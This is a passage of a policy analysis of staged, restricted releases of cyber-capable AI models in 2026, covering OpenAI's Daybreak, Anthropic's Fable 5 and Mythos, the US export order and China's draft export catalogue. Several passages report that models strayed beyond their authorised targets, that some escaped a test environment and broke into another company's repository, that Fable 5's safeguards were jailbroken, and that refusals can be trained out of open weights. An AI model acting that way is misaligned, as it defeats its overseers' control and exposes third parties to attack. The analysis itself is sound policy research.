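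Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for vetted security users, and OpenAI says thousands of professionals take part. It has a Red tier for people who attack systems with permission and a Blue tier for defenders. OpenAI initially gave only a small number of approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes this limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI rates the danger as "Critical", the same level as Astra and one above the previous "High" rating, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

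Some security researchers complain that the Blue tier's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The government tests of GLM-5.2 support this complaint, since the model refused none of the exploit-building tasks CAISI checked it on. OpenAI has responded by adding support for defenders while keeping access staged. It has announced a $1 billion initiative for programme members who protect critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid and water systems.

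OpenAI also searches open-source software itself, free of charge. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that one such search cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel. The low cost, about $1,300 per flaw, suggests that an AI developer can help many maintainers without giving any of them the model. However, the developer then decides whose software to scan.

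A restriction can also protect people from the model itself. In one OpenAI test that tempts models to go beyond their assigned targets, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. Verifying users' identities doesn't prevent this behaviour, so OpenAI has added monitoring for misbehaviour and makes the model check in more often during high-risk work. The risk of such behaviour is a safety reason to start with a few closely monitored customers, even if others are trustworthy.

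Google, both a developer and a Glasswing partner, also restricted initial access to its newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced the model on 30 September. That alone is little evidence of motive, because companies also stage launches to find faults or ration computing, and Google could already use a competitor's model on its own code.

### Competitors in the safety policies

Both Anthropic and OpenAI mention competitors in the policies meant to determine when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy has changed again since then, but the changes listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026)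 do not involve pausing. They cover the danger thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and how risk reports are prepared.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

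These clauses follow the logic of the invented example in the theory section, where a developer stopped holding back once a rival's release meant that holding back would prevent less harm. A developer that cared only about harm might write the same clause, so the clauses do not prove that either company is insincere. OpenAI's version is easier to check because it requires a public statement. Anthropic's gives the company a reason to keep its rivals behind, because under that policy only a developer with a lead is in a position to stop. The limits on AI research in Fable 5 would then serve safety by helping the company stay ahead, but only if it uses its lead to be careful.

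GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests in April, yet Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted. At the beginning of June, CyberScoop was still reporting that Anthropic would not release such models to the public because the safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. It had said in late May that it expected to release models of this class within weeks, once the safeguards were ready, so the change was less abrupt than it looked. If Anthropic had merely been copying its competitor's timing, it would probably have released such a model in April.

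The later loosening of cybersecurity restrictions is harder to interpret. Early figures show about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is equally strong. More accurate filters could explain the drop, but so could commercial pressure, as Chinese and American competitors had released stronger models in the meantime. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests now get through and how many harmless ones are no longer blocked.

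### What the companies gained and gave up

Restricting access brought Anthropic publicity as it prepared to sell shares to the public. When it released Fable 5, it had confidentially filed to do so at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mocked Anthropic's approach as clever marketing, comparing it to building a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million. OpenAI had offered its own restricted cyber model a week after Mythos Preview appeared. Axios concluded that selective access lets both developers keep dangerous functions from most people while still earning money from them before selling shares.

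A shortage of computing power may have limited the sales Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos Preview. In June, the company planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough capacity. If it was equally short of capacity in April, it could not have served Mythos Preview to everyone anyway, so it lost fewer sales than the model's price would suggest. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this.

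Protection from copying is a more measurable gain. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that would-be copiers collect 90–99% less data because of the techniques in Fable 5.2. Companies gain less from usage data than Commey's theory suggests. Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to detect attacks that spread across many requests, but promises not to train new models on it. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers refuse training on their data.

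The same safeguards annoy paying customers. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, users disliked Fable 5's refusal of harmless science questions, its price, its absence from most subscription plans and the 30-day storage rule. Anthropic has since reduced the blocks and cut the price. It is also testing a way for customers such as Salesforce and Stripe to keep the monitored data on their own systems. These changes suggest that the complaints mattered commercially. The US government's June order hurt Anthropic much more, because it led the company to withdraw both models from all customers. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

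OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September. Releasing nothing is the most expensive form of restraint, because a shelved model brings in no subscriptions while competitors keep selling theirs. The decision is therefore better evidence of concern about harm than a limited launch would be. But OpenAI also had a financial reason to hold the model back. Its models had already escaped a test environment that summer and broken into part of another company's code repository, and another incident could have brought lawsuits and tighter regulation.

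## Case study: the US order against foreign access

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. Officials have given more than one reason for it, and the episode has since influenced how American developers release models.

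### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, as it wrote that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

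Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

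In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list named more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department ended the controls on both models on 30 June.

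| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale to the public, with safeguards | Available to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Open to approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls end | Controls end, but Anthropic still supplies only approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | No change |

The last two rows matter most to foreign defenders. After the legal ban on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government before it readmitted its international partners, so in practice an informal arrangement replaced the ban.

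Some accounts of these events mix up the models or the dates. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) referred to a jailbreak of Mythos, but Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5, the version with the safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote that Lutnick's two letters were one week apart, but he dated them two weeks apart.

### A new use of export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a license without publishing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China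 and Russia.

The order applied inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export. Companies can fall under this rule without meaning to export anything. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software to check whether foreign employees' requests passed through it.

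Three things about the order were new, according to Mayer Brown. First, the department had never controlled an AI model itself, only weights or source code. Second, it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or technology. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that power now. Third, Lutnick applied a regulation about particular countries to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis.

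Four House members, two from each party, raised similar doubts in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had held the consultation and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

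Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not test the department's claim to this power.

### The jailbreak

Lutnick's letter named the risk that military-intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. He gave Anthropic no evidence for it. For anything more specific, the public has to rely on what officials told reporters or posted online.

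David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest official account on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic had said the evening before that the government had offered it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the examples it had seen were a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

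Anthropic's first statement slightly understated the finding. On 30 June, the company disclosed that Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But it reported that every model it tested could produce the same code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot in China. If so, Chinese users could get everything the order withheld in Amazon's report from a domestic model. These are Anthropic's own tests of its own product, although the company says CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and judged both very strong.

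Officials could still have been right to worry. A bypass that produces harmless output may lead to one that produces harmful output, and Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official also told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. That is a defender-first window with the US government as the defender, and the argument for it doesn't depend on how serious Amazon's finding was.

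Nationality is a poor filter for this danger. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital could not. The use of nationality may reflect the available law more than the government's motive. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order creating a review of new models for up to 30 days, but the review was voluntary and the government had no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Export law did let officials compel compliance, but it was designed to restrict foreigners. If Sacks is right that officials first asked for a fix or a complete withdrawal, they would have preferred a remedy that ignored nationality.

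### The alleged Chinese access

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 13 June that the White House also acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti cited one unnamed person and could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The claim remains unconfirmed. Nolan's retelling adds that the group used the jailbreak that Amazon found, which Albergotti did not report.

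More is known about the government's objection to one of Anthropic's partners. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, was among the roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June. Soon afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relays a WIRED investigation. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, but its parent company, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests, including in semiconductors. SK Telecom denied having any connections to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

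These may be two versions of the same story. On 26 June, Semafor described its earlier scoop as concerning partners "too closely linked to China", reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. If so, nobody broke in, and the "China-linked group" was an approved customer that Washington distrusted. This would also explain Anthropic's denial, because it had removed SK Telecom before the talks about the jailbreak began. The connection between the stories is only an inference, but neither establishes that anyone in China used Mythos.

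Two White House officials told The Washington Post that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Anthropic had submitted 111 partner organisations for government approval, then added 50 more without promptly disclosing them, and officials found the Korean operator while checking the additions. By this account, the jailbreak triggered the order, but officials had already lost some confidence in how Anthropic chose its users.

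### The Pentagon dispute and other motives

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk over its limits on military use, which covered mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was contesting the label in court when the June order arrived. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

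The order seems unlikely to have been simple revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also resells its models and so stood to lose money from a shutdown. The department lifted the controls within three weeks. By then, the administration had also asked OpenAI, which had no part in that dispute, to limit GPT-5.6.

But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. Officials attribute the difference to Amodei's refusal and told Politico they had spent hours asking for cooperation. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and had not heard of any national security threat before that. Outsiders can't tell who is right without a record of the calls. The Pentagon dispute could easily have made officials less patient without being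 the reason they acted.

Competition is harder to separate from safety here, because officials mentioned both. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Lutnick, on approving Fable 5, said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Yet taking a leading American product off the world market is an odd way to compete, and the lost American sales are evidence that officials feared something.

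The second letter fits the strategy reading better. From 26 June, a foreign engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but an engineer at a European bank could not, even if the bank protected more people. Officials may have preferred organisations they could supervise, which would be a safety reason, or wanted American organisations to benefit first, and the letter alone is compatible with both motives.

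### What the order cost, and the case for it

Foreign and American defenders lost Anthropic's best models at the same time. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked Lutnick to lift the ban, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Some of them worked for Google, an Anthropic competitor that might have gained customers from the shutdown, so their complaint is hard to dismiss as self-interest.

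Matthew Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the order worked against the administration's plan. The White House had wanted American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as possible before rivals had similar models. Ferren put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind, so 18 days was 7% to 20% of that lead. Defenders lost less than that because they kept Opus 4.8 and other tools.

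The damage to American credibility may last longer. Ferren cited reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had warned other G7 leaders about depending on American models. Governments that fear another shutdown have more reason to look for alternatives, and Chinese developers offer some. If those governments switched, American companies would lose sales and any safety benefit would weaken, because Washington has no control over who uses a Chinese model. Ferren would restrict China by closing the loopholes that let its firms obtain advanced American-designed chips, and he would set limits on models openly and consistently. Several European politicians concluded that their countries needed their own AI.

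The case for the order is that a company should not have the last word on whether its own product is safe enough. Anthropic judged the bypass minor, but it also stood to lose revenue by withdrawing Fable 5, while other people would have suffered most of the harm if it was wrong. In the terms of Commey's equation, a company counts only a share of that harm. A government can in principle count all of it, and may have intelligence that the company lacks. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and no state leaves decisions about those to the manufacturer. (He made the comparison on 30 June, the day the controls ended.)

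In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The dispute is therefore mainly about evidence and procedure, and the administration's case is weak on both. Lutnick gave the company no details, and the government has still not published a technical assessment that would justify a worldwide ban.

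Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can obtain it. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale would have let both sides debate the severity of the jailbreak and not just Amodei's willingness to cooperate, but a government could hardly rely on scores that companies gave their own models.

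### Approval of later models

The US lifted the controls conditionally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

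After this, developers were less free to decline a voluntary review, because they had all seen what could follow a refusal. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. An official had already told Axios that any future model beyond Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that individual decisions of this kind can add up to something like a rule before a formal one exists.

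By mid-July, the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true, since the administration could decide who gets a model first without deciding whether it is released. But control over early access is enough to favour some companies over others.

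The standards behind these choices are still mostly secret. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed another voluntary agreement, an accord on internal controls and outside audits (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Five days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

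Outsiders have meanwhile lost some of their ability to check the government's judgement. The White House asked officials at CAISI, which now has "superintelligence" in its name, to report informally to a White House office, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing safety reports on certain models. The centre has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it money.

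The companies met the new force in early December. They have promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent board is to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. These commitments concern oversight inside the companies and do not settle what a developer must prove before it may sell a cyber-capable model abroad, the question raised in Lutnick's first letter.

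## Case study: how China responded

The June order changed little for Chinese firms, because Anthropic had already barred them from all its models. Beijing could do nothing about that ban. It could only build its own defences and decide what to do with Chinese models, and it has done some of both. Chinese commentators discussed Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, a minister called it a threat in September, and the government proposed export controls in October. By November, several Chinese developers had weakened or withheld their new models.

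### From respect to alarm

*Claude Mythos*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, translated some of the first reactions. Claude has many users among Chinese programmers despite the ban, although some people call it "anti-China AI" because of Dario Amodei's views on export controls. Few commentators openly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model. An opinion piece on the technology site GeekPark defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that people would build defences only if Anthropic disclosed the threat, but that releasing the model could set off a catastrophe. The writer added that nobody yet knew whether this judgement was correct.

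GeekPark's sister publication for company founders was more suspicious. It imagined Amodei warning that evil states would have the same capability within six months to a year, then selling companies protection according to what they paid and what values they held. It added that "collecting protection money makes money too." It also worried that once the leading laboratories stop selling their best models, laboratories that are behind can't distil them and will find it hard even to learn how the models solve problems. If that is right, restricting access lengthens the leaders' lead. A popular technology blogger, Cyber Zen Heart, thought Anthropic was sincerely worried about safety but also asserting its power over prices.

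ChinaTalk's selection also included the complaint that Project Glasswing put China at a disadvantage. Mosk's later comparison of the project's partners with Chinese firms gave this complaint some support, at least for the products that Chinese firms make.

China has tried to make up for some of this with its own tools. The large Chinese security firm 360 was using AI by 24 April to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, as Gallagher (2026) reported in *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*. The government has also held national trials of AI in cyber defence. According to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo (2026), 251 teams from 151 organisations used AI to find vulnerabilities, detect attacks, analyse security logs and spot suspicious behaviour by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). In September, the government published a new version of its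 AI safety framework, which paid special attention to agents for the first time, including the risk that they leak passwords. The number of teams is not a good measure of the quality of their models, so it is unclear how much of the partners' advantage these efforts have offset.

Chinese officials followed the American restrictions closely. On 22 June, ten days after Lutnick's order, Shenzhen's trade promotion centre included it in a weekly bulletin on foreign trade measures. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August, officials were privately worried that someone could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon.

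Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, expressed this fear publicly on 13 September. In a signed article in the journal of China's internet regulator, he named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much easier to find vulnerabilities and develop malware. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Chen gave no example of an attack, as Stan (2026) noted in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*. Changes in cyber offence and defence were only second on his list of six risks, after AI's effect on political security.

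The article is reasonable evidence that China's leaders took the American models seriously, even though an intelligence minister has reasons to emphasise foreign threats, just as a developer has reasons to emphasise its model's power. The article is weaker evidence about the motive for China's export controls, because restricting Chinese exports does not stop anyone from using Mythos against China.

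### The draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts a longer list, for which exporters in practice need a licence. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposed 40 additions. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counted six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items.

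One of the bans covers hacking tools, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes as technologies that use AI to generate malicious code, adapt it to get past defences and vary it automatically to avoid detection. The ban applies to tools that meet certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools for finding vulnerabilities would need only a licence. This distinction is sensible because, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out, such tools serve both defenders and attackers. But the catalogue governs only exports, so it would not stop a Chinese company from building a malicious-code generator and selling it within China, including to the state.

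It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a general model like Kimi K3, which can write exploits but was not built to do so. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest it may matter whether a system is specifically or mainly intended for a sensitive use. If so, the hacking ban may miss most cyber-capable models, and a separate item on large models would matter more.

That item requires a licence for exporting a large model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture. It applies to any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

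- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk (2026) checked which models qualify. By 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had at least 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but none of these came from DeepSeek or Z.ai. Irregular found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the best open model at multi-stage attacks, yet it would need a licence only if it ranked highly enough. The size conditions are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A model could meet the ranking condition because it is good at hacking, if that counts as a "specialised ability", but it could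 also meet it by being one of the ten safest in the world, which makes no sense as a precaution against misuse.

More models will soon exceed the parameter limit. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

### Open weights and hosted services

The licence also depends on how the model reaches its foreign users, as the Commerce Ministry explained in answers to reporters reprinted by the Chinese technology news site ITHome (2026). The table shows the proposed treatment of a model that meets one of the three conditions.

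| How the model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| An app, a website or an API, the connection through which other software uses a model | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| The Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An automatic licence may be available |
| Publication as open source | An automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the company applies |
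| Installation on someone else's computers abroad | An ordinary licence |
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the catalogue |

Lutnick's June order covered the first row of this table, because Anthropic's customers used the models only over the internet. Beijing's catalogue would exempt such use, so it would not stop a foreign hacker from using a powerful Chinese model through its website. A safety argument for the exemption is that a company that hosts its model keeps control over how people use it.

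By that argument, open weights should face the strictest rule, but the ministry proposes nearly the opposite. A company would need an ordinary licence to install its model on a single foreign bank's computers, yet would get approval almost automatically to publish the same weights to the whole world. The proposal does not protect Chinese trade secrets either, because publication gives away more than a private sale does.

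The best explanation is probably that China gains too much from open models to restrict them. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won Chinese developers trust and users around the world, though it has reduced their revenue somewhat. ChinaTalk also notes that the exemption for published technology gives companies a reason to release models quickly, because a model released before the rules take effect stays outside them.

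Akin describes the automatic licence as available only for restricted technologies, so a developer presumably could not use it to publish a model that fell under the hacking ban. How much protection this provides depends on where the ministries set the thresholds and whether they apply the ban to general models.

### Registration and the wait for final rules

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any listed technology in advance, and exports already under way must be registered too. The requirement covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it to foreign users, and transferring its ownership or control to a foreign party. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence and that the proposed bans are not yet in force. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that imposed registration at the draft stage,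 and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

Companies have to work out for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing open-source models. Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled which activities companies had to register.

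The rule on foreign control has a recent precedent. In December 2025, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was reversed because of a Chinese security review. ChinaTalk expects a similar sale to need an export licence under the final rules, even if the company moved abroad first. The rule has little to do with protecting the public from hackers, because a change of owner would not have made Manus's technology more dangerous.

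Public comments closed on 15 November, and China had not issued a final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, said the scope was still to be settled after the comments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December.

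Such delays are normal. A draft from December 2022 became final a year later (Covington, *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export*, 2023). Another opened for comment on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*), and the ministry announced the final version on 15 July (CGTN, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, 2025). At the same pace, the new rules would take effect between late April and October 2027, 12 to 18 months after Mythos Preview appeared. That is long enough for Chinese developers to publish at least one more generation of models under the existing rules.

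### What the developers changed

Chinese developers began limiting their models' cyber functions before the catalogue was final. In early November, Tencent released Hy4 after reducing its cyber functions, and Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said at an event in Hong Kong that month that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm. He expected their biological abilities to follow soon.

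Z.ai had acted before the draft, so the draft doesn't explain all of this. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. That was two months before Announcement 48 and a month before Chen's article. It resembles a very short defender-first window, except that defenders received a list of their own flaws instead of the model. This places little burden on a developer and gives attackers nothing new. How well it worked depends on how many organisations fixed the flaws before the weights came out, and they may have had little time.

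Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, although the draft rules would have given it an automatic licence to publish them. It may have feared misuse or been uncertain about the final rules. It also has a commercial reason, because customers who can't download the full model have to use it through Alibaba. Mladenovic and colleagues' theory predicts that developers will close their models as they approach the front of the race, whether or not they worry about hackers.

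No outside test has confirmed how much Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' cyber capabilities. Ding and Anderson cite none, so for now the public has only the companies' own claims. A comparison would be fairly easy to start, because AISI and CAISI have already tested Kimi K3 and could run the same exercises on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A lower score would not be conclusive, because a developer can reduce a model's hacking in several ways, some easier to undo than others. It can put a filter in front of the model, but users who download the weights can run the model without it. It can train the model to refuse, but users can often undo this with some further training. Or it can remove hacking material from the training data, which should be harder to reverse because the model never learned the skill. Testers would need to retrain any downloadable version on a modest amount of exploit code and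 see how quickly the ability returns. They can't do this with the latest Qwen because only Alibaba has the weights.

The claim that the new models are worse at attack and better at defence is also somewhat doubtful. A model that can't write exploits should be less useful to defenders who need to confirm flaws, even if it is better at reading logs or writing patches. If testers found no loss of defensive ability, the model might still be able to write exploits but refuse to.

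### The six tests applied to Beijing

The Chinese draft has the same weakness as Lutnick's order, in that it excludes users by location and not by the risk that they will misuse the technology. A Chinese company would need a licence to transfer an advanced vulnerability-finding technology to a hospital group in Kenya, but the catalogue would not stop it from supplying a criminal in Shanghai, though other Chinese laws might. The ministry says that the draft targets no particular country, but it promises more help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. Membership is no evidence that a country's hackers are harmless, so this promise fits competitive strategy better than safety as an explanation.

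The draft's choice of functions only partly fits the safety reading. It bans malicious-code generators and requires licenses for vulnerability finders, which is close to what would be expected of a safety measure. But it also covers the design of AI and memory chips and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI processors, which help a rival compete but are not tools for attack.

Beijing would give up fairly little under its own proposal. The ministry says that companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technologies, and they could keep selling access to even the largest models over the internet. The developers risk more. By withholding the weights, Alibaba may lose some users of Qwen, one of the world's most downloaded families of open models. That loss would count against a simple profit motive only if the customers Alibaba gains in return are worth less to it than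 the users it loses.

Beijing has been more open than Washington in one respect. It published its draft and gave the public a month to comment, whereas Lutnick wrote privately to a single company. The ministry says it consulted research institutes and major companies beforehand. But it has released no technical evidence of the danger, and Washington released none for its order either. Withholding weights also makes claims of danger harder to check, because anyone with enough hardware can test an open model without its developer's permission.

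Z.ai's warnings and the national trials have given Chinese defenders some help. The licence for vulnerability finders would make Chinese companies slower to share that technology with defenders abroad. The delay would hurt those defenders if Chinese models are the cheapest tools many of them can get, as the government tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro suggest.

The draft's top-ten condition tracks China's position in the AI race more closely than it tracks danger. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, and the condition does something similar automatically. Suppose a model with fewer than 2 trillion parameters needs a licence only because it ranks tenth. If a new American model pushes it down to eleventh, it no longer needs one, even though it is just as good at hacking as before. Lifting the requirement could be justified on safety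 grounds if attackers could now use the American model instead, but they may not have access to it.

### Fear of misuse, protection of assets or imitation

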